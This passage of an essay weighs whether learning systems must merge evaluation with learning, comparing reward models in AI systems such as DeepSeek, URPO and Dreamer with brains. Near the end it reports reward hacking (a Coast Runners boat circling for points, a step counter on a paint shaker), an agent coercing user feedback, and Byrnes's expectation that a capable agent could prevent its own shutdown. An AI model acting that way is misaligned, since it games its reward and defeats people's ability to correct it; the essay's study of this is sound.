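|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | DeepMind's Atari player, game score | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 2017 | Agents trained on human comparisons, reward model | pass | pass | pass | **fail** | pass |
| 2019 | MuZero on Atari, predicted reward | partly | **fail** | **fail** | **fail** | pass |
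| 2022 | InstructGPT, reward model | pass | pass | **fail** | pass | pass |
| 2022 | Constitutional AI, reward model | pass | pass | **fail** | pass | pass |
| 2023 | Google's dialogue model, judge from the same checkpoint | pass | pass | **fail** | pass | pass |
| 2023 | DreamerV3, predicted reward | pass | partly | pass | **fail** | pass |
| 2024 | Self-rewarding language model, own grades | partly | partly | **fail** | **fail** | pass |
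| 2024 | SELF-JUDGE, frozen copy | pass | pass | **fail** | pass | pass |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero, answer keys and tests | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 2025 | AlphaProof, proof checker | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 2025 | TTRL, majority vote | **fail** | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 2025 | Self-certainty | **fail** | **fail** | **fail** | **fail** | pass |
| 2025 | Absolute Zero, solving problems | pass | pass | pass | pass | depends on a filter |
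| 2025 | URPO, open-ended tasks | partly | **fail** | **fail** | **fail** | pass |
| 2025 | Kimi K2, open-ended tasks | partly | unclear | **fail** | **fail** | pass |
| 2025 | Dreamer 4, predicted reward during practice | pass | **fail** | **fail** | pass | pass |
| 2025 | DeepSeekMath-V2, verifier | pass | pass | **fail** | **fail** | pass |
| 2026 | CoRe video generator, scoring head | partly | **fail** | **fail** | **fail** | pass |
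| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4 specialists, hard-to-check tasks | partly | **fail** | **fail** | **fail** | pass |

The self-rewarding model gets "partly" twice because it had learned to grade from human rankings and a copy of it from the start of each round did the grading. CoRe's scoring head learned from human preferences but relies on the generator's features. These systems aren't a random sample, so the number of failures in a column doesn't measure how common that kind of mixing is.

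Only majority voting and self-certainty take their reward entirely from the model being trained. Both are research methods, and neither produced lasting gains in the long tests on small models. The systems that companies built for users all kept some human labels, written rubrics or answer keys.

Among language models, sharing weights between evaluator and policy is the newest kind of mixing. Every language model in the table from before 2024 had an evaluator with its own weights. Shared origin is much more common. Every evaluator built on a pretrained model shares an origin with its policy, and the evaluators with a separate origin are either programs or networks that started from random weights.

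Coupled updating is older than either, since the 2017 reward model changed while the policy trained. InstructGPT then froze its reward model, so reward models at first became more separate from the policy. No case in the table clearly fails the reach criterion, mostly because these policies can only submit text or make moves in a game.

Engineers have moved back towards separating reward and policy several times. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with answer keys and tests instead of a learned reward model. SELF-JUDGE kept its judge fixed, whereas the self-rewarding loop kept replacing its judge, and JURY-RL used a proof checker to check the answer chosen by majority vote. Whether reward and policy are separate depends more on the type of task than on the date. DeepSeek released R1-Zero and V4 in consecutive years, and V4's specialists grade themselves only on tasks that are hard to check.

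### Four reasons to merge

Grading a research report takes many of the same abilities as writing one, such as understanding the question and weighing the evidence. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) cites this overlap as its reason for using one network in both roles. If evaluators didn't need these abilities, simple programs could have graded the open-ended tasks of URPO, K2 and V4, and their rows in the table would look like R1-Zero's.

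This explains why the evaluator is a large language model, but not why it should be the policy. DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier has extensive mathematical knowledge and its own weights. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested the question more directly in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to pick the better of two stories, used the judges to train story-writing policies, and measured the results with a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes. When the policy had 4 billion parameters, larger judges that answered without reasoning first kept producing better policies, even once the judges were larger than the policy. The policy was therefore not the best available judge. The case for self-grading is strongest when a company is training its most capable model, because it may have no better model to use as the judge.

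Greater accuracy didn't reliably make a judge more useful for training either. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed more often with the 32-billion-parameter model about existing stories, but in seven of eight matched settings, judges that answered directly trained better policies. When the judge and the policy had 4 billion parameters each, the direct judge's policy peaked at an Elo rating (a score based on pairwise wins) of 961. The reasoning judge's policy peaked at 803 and then fell to 501.

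Raychev and colleagues also trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference. Their reference model agreed with the Reddit votes on only 79% of pairs, and a small follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive. Still, the results suggest that a judge with a better grasp of quality can be a worse source of reward. That would weaken the functional-necessity argument, which holds that the evaluator must use the learner's concepts because they are the best.

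A fixed evaluator can also become unreliable over time, a problem Lu and colleagues call "competence mismatch". If fixed evaluators stayed reliable, there would be little reason to retrain those in the 2017 system, K2, DeepSeekMath-V2 and CoRe, and all four systems would probably not use coupled updating. *Cooper* (2025) trains a reward model alongside the policy and reports that the updates counter reward hacking. But the updates rely on outside language models, so an evaluator can be kept current without getting all its information from the policy.

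A third reason is the extra work and expense of a separate reward model. Lu and colleagues complain that separate models make the training pipeline cumbersome, and *SPARK* (2025), which also trains one model in both roles, describes external reward models as costly. If a second network added neither work nor expense, Dreamer 4 and URPO would have much less reason to share weights. V4 might still share them, since DeepSeek also expects the policy's reasoning to make its grades more robust.

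URPO's results suggest that merging does more than save money. Each training batch combines problems with known answers, sets of answers that people or other judges have ranked, and open-ended prompts. When the model scores a ranked set, its reward is Kendall's $\tau$, which measures how well two orderings agree:

$$\tau = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\operatorname{sign}\big[(s_i-s_j)(g_i-g_j)\big]$$

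Here $N$ is the number of answers, $s_i$ is the model's score for answer $i$, and $g_i$ is that answer's true rank, where a higher number means a better answer. Suppose the correct order is A, B, C and the model scores them 8, 9 and 5. It orders two of the three pairs correctly and one incorrectly, so $\tau = (1+1-1)/3 = 1/3$. On open-ended prompts, the model writes several answers and scores them together, and these scores become the reward.

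With a 7-billion-parameter model, URPO scored 44.84 on AlpacaEval, compared with 42.24 for a baseline with a separate judge. Its reasoning average was 35.66 against 32.66, and it was slightly better at judging, scoring 85.15 on RewardBench against 83.55. If the baseline's judge stayed frozen, as in the standard pipeline, URPO's judge differed from it in two ways, because it shared the policy's weights and kept learning. A separate judge that kept learning from the same data might do just as well. Lu and colleagues insist on outside preference data because a model that learned to judge only from its own output might exploit the weaknesses in its own reward.

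Finally, nearly everyone now starts from a pretrained network, and often from the same one for both reward and policy. That shared origin is the only reason InstructGPT, Constitutional AI, Google's dialogue model and SELF-JUDGE don't pass every test.

Only two of these four reasons support the view that the brain had to be built this way: the evaluator needs the policy's knowledge, and fixed evaluators become outdated. The other two, saving money and reusing pretrained networks, would matter to engineers even if separate evaluators worked perfectly.

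### The inference from machines to brains

An argument that uses these systems to explain the brain might go like this:

1. Engineers can freely choose between separating evaluation from learning and mixing them.
2. On open-ended tasks, those who build the most capable systems choose to mix them.
3. They do so because mixed systems work better.
4. Published work fairly represents the designs that engineers have tried.
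5. Engineers mix the same things that brains mix.
6. So brains mix evaluation with learning because any capable learner has to.

Engineers are freer than evolution. DeepSeek could drop the critic and then the learned reward model, while evolution has to modify animals that are already working. But engineers also build on what already exists. All the judges and policies that Raychev and colleagues trained came from the Qwen3 family, and URPO started from Qwen2.5. If teams start with the same few pretrained models and training algorithms, their similar designs are much weaker evidence than independent discoveries would be. Some of the mixing of reward and policy in machines may therefore be a historical accident too.

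The second premise is partly true, since K2 and V4 mix reward and policy on open-ended tasks. The third has much less support. DeepSeek published no comparison that isolates the effect of self-grading, and Lee, Kim and colleagues got about the same result whether SELF-JUDGE's judge was a frozen copy of the policy or the current one.

Published work probably also makes mergers look better than they are. Suppose 20 teams try a merger that makes no real difference, and their results vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. About three teams will see an improvement of more than one point. If only those three write papers, every published merger will show an improvement. Some failures are published, since the studies of majority voting reported collapses, and Su and colleagues reported their failed attempts at retraining along with the one that worked. But the size of the bias is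 hard to estimate, and researchers who introduce a merged system have an incentive to find that merging helps.

The fifth premise is the weakest, because much of the mixing in the table has no clear counterpart in the brain. In machines, reward and policy most often fail to be separate because they share an origin, but the hypothalamus isn't a second copy of a pretrained cortex. The finch's song-grading area and its song-producing areas contain different neurons that exchange signals, so they don't share weights as V4's two roles do. Brains also use more varied signals than most of these systems, which use a single score. The essay in Asterisk reports that fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which signal to different compartments of the fly's learning centre.

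Source and coupled updating are easier to compare between machines and brains. The finch grades itself by a learned standard, people seem to learn from their own confidence, and Byrnes's thought assessors keep learning throughout an animal's life. The comparison therefore makes most sense for these two tests and least sense for shared weights, the kind of mixing that has grown most among recent language models.

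Even if all five premises were true, they would show only that mixing reward and policy is a good design. Showing that a capable learner has to mix them would also require evidence that separate designs hit a limit.

### Does evolution tangle things together?

The kludge reading also depends on the questionable premise that evolution tends to leave things tangled that a designer would keep separate. Simon (1962) argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* that complex systems are likely to evolve from stable parts.

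He illustrated this with two watchmakers whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Tempus assembles a watch in one go, and if the phone rings before he finishes, the unfinished watch falls apart. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, then joins ten groups into a larger one, and finally joins ten of those into a watch, so an interruption costs him only a little work. If an interruption is equally likely at every step, with probability $p$, the average number of steps needed to assemble $n$ pieces without one is

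$$\frac{(1-p)^{-n}-1}{p}$$

With $p = 0.01$, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps per watch. Hora needs about 10.6 steps for each of his 111 assemblies, or 1,170 in total. (This makes Tempus about 2,000 times slower. Simon's own estimate was 4,000, because he counted only five steps for each of Hora's attempts, including the successful ones, which take ten.)

Simon called a complex system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak but not negligible. Each part behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it depends on the others only in an aggregate way. His example was a building with well-insulated walls between the rooms and thin partitions dividing each room. After a few hours, each room has an even temperature, but the rooms still differ. From then on, one thermometer per room is enough to track the changes until the whole building reaches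 a single temperature several days later.

Simon's idea of near decomposability, though not about reward, lets us ask how strongly reward and policy are connected instead of whether they are separate. In Byrnes's model, an assessor sends the hypothalamus one number rather than the activity of the whole cortex, which is roughly what Simon meant by an aggregate. Meta's weekly collection of human judgements for Llama 2 was similar, since each reward model changed only when the company trained a new one. V4's specialists are far from nearly decomposable, because a single update can change both how they answer and how they grade.

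Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested one reason why evolution might keep parts separate. They evolved small simulated networks to detect, from eight pixels, whether there was an object on both the left and the right. In some runs they selected networks only for correct answers, and in others they also selected for shorter connections, because connections between real neurons take energy and material.

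After 25,000 generations, the networks with a connection cost scored 0.42 on a standard measure of modularity, which is higher when nodes connect mostly within their own group. The others scored 0.18. The inputs from the left and right sides ended up in separate modules in 56% of the runs with a connection cost and in none of those without. When the task changed to detecting an object on either side, the modular networks typically adapted in 3 generations and the others in 65. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues found in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015) that connection costs also lead networks to evolve modules within modules, much like Hora's watches.

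These experiments count against a simple version of the kludge reading. If connections use a lot of resources, evolution would tend to remove useless ones, so a pathway that carries learned predictions to the hypothalamus probably does something useful. But it may not be necessary. Clune and colleagues also found many non-modular networks that solved the task perfectly, so a tangled network can work well even when the task doesn't require tangling. The left and right sides of their task are also easy to handle separately, which may not be true of evaluation and learning.

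Connecting two functions inside one language model usually takes few resources, while running a second model takes a lot of memory and computation. Saving resources is therefore often a reason to merge functions in language models, whereas in brains it is a reason to keep them separate. When engineers merge functions to save resources, this tells us little about why brains mix evaluation with learning despite the resources the connections require.

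### Three positions

The strongest argument that reward and policy must be mixed comes from tasks at the limit of what anyone can judge. Evaluating a new mathematical theory takes concepts that perhaps only the system developing it has. A copy of that system frozen a month ago lacks them, and every other model and most people may lack them too. Reward models become outdated, and R2M's reward model became more accurate when it could use the policy's hidden states. On this view, the designs in the table that keep reward and policy separate succeed because their tasks were easy to check or their training runs were short. But nobody has shown a system improving for long on open-ended tasks with only its own evaluations, and performance declined in the attempts in mathematics.

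One argument that mixing is merely convenient is that engineers can easily undo it. In SELF-JUDGE, freezing the judge caused no measurable loss in performance. Four of the systems in the table would be completely separate if their evaluators had started from another pretrained model. R1-Zero also became very good at mathematics with an evaluator that contained almost no mathematical knowledge. The argument has a gap too, because no one has shown that an evaluator can stay fixed through a long training run on open-ended work. If engineers have to keep replacing it with better ones, only part of the mixing was merely for convenience.

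The third position is that a learned evaluator has to develop along with the learner, while an external standard stays separate from both. This position fits the cases in the table best. DreamerV3 keeps updating its learned model of the reward, but the game still awards the real points. Retraining CoRe's scoring head made the generated videos worse until real videos and human preferences constrained it. K2's judge keeps learning from tasks with known answers.

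Byrnes thinks programmers will write an explicit reward function for brain-like AI. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he argues that motivation can't arise from learning alone. If MuZero's reward were always 0, he says, it would act at random forever and never start to fight for justice. But he doesn't think the reward function has to be a human one. In *Two subsystems*, he suggests that a drive such as curiosity may be necessary for general intelligence, at least early in training, while hunger and the social instincts aren't. A programmer could instead reward a system for predicting stock prices.

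Byrnes adds in *Foom & Doom 2* that programmers write the reward functions of reinforcement learning agents in code, not in natural language. That is no longer true of every system, since K2 and V4 get part of their reward from rubrics written in natural language. But Byrnes is talking about a future kind of AI that relies on reinforcement learning much more than today's language models do. Even there, he acknowledges, the code could include a second learning algorithm, so an explicit reward function doesn't have to be fixed.

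The third position is slightly too strong in saying "has", because DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier kept up with the generator even though it was a separate network, and Ong and colleagues' judge kept up without changing its weights.

### Rewards from the environment

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) want the anchor to be grounded rewards, which measure what happens in the world, instead of human judgements. If an expert scores a proposed experiment before anyone runs it, they argue, an agent can't learn to find ideas that the expert underrates. A tutoring agent could learn from its student's exam results, and an agent that designs materials could learn from measurements of their strength. A person's report that a cake tasted good also counts as grounded, because the person has eaten it.

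One such measurement isn't enough for an assistant that has to pursue many goals. Silver and Sutton therefore propose a neural network that chooses and combines measurements to suit the user. For someone who wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's satisfaction would adjust the network, so the agent would optimise the measurements while a slower process optimised the reward itself.

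This proposal is a version of the third position. It would pass the test for source because its measurements come from outside the policy. It would fail the test for coupled updating because its reward network keeps changing while the agent learns, and it would usually fail the test for reach because the agent acts in the same world that supplies the measurements.

Reach is central to Byrnes's (2025) reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. An agent rewarded for a user's steps could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker. If user feedback were part of the reward, the agent could force the user to give positive feedback. Byrnes doesn't think learning the reward solves this. A reward network might learn how to combine 100 measurements, but if every possible combination rewards something dangerous when a powerful agent pursues it, a better way of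 choosing among them won't help.

Byrnes's argument depends on the claim that every available reward is dangerous. He supports it with examples and challenges others to propose a reward he can't break. This doesn't prove that no safe reward exists, and Byrnes thinks one probably does. His point about reach is enough for the question of separation, because grounding a reward in the environment makes it external without making it secure.

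### No engineer outside the brain

The most important difference between the machines in the table and a brain is that no outside engineer can reset or replace a brain's evaluator. As Byrnes's reply describes, engineers usually train an agent, watch what it does and, if they don't like the result, turn it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. When a boat in the game *Coast Runners* collected points by going round in circles, its programmers could have added rewards for following the course. Evolution can change the reward circuits of later generations, but it can't repair those of a living animal.

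People can interfere with their own rewards to some extent. Byrnes points out that someone may avoid an addictive drug, even though taking it would be rewarding, because they expect to regret it. A person with an opioid addiction may take naltrexone to make the drug less rewarding. In Byrnes's terms, the learned value estimate overrules the reward and then changes it. A machine that did this would fail the test of reach. The learner corrects the reward using what it has learned, without needing anyone outside the brain to decide that the reward is wrong.

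This difference limits what the successful separate designs show about brains. A frozen evaluator works partly because someone can notice when it becomes outdated and train a new one. An animal has to keep learning for years without that help, so it may need an evaluator that can adapt on its own. Mixing reward and policy could therefore be necessary for learners that nobody supervises, but not for every capable learner.

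A brain has no engineer to fix it, which is also a reason to keep part of its evaluator fixed. CoRe's developers could start again when retraining ruined their videos, but an animal whose sense of hunger drifted that badly might starve. Both considerations favour something like Byrnes's arrangement for a brain, in which hardwired circuits correct learned predictions that keep changing.

No system in the table tests this directly, because people chose its training data, watched its progress and decided when to stop. The agents that Silver and Sutton hope for would be a closer comparison, since they would learn from one continuous stream of experience over years. Their engineers could still turn them off and edit the reward, but Byrnes expects that to stop working once an agent can plan well enough to foresee and prevent a shutdown. If so, the agent, like an animal, would be left with whatever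 evaluator it had.
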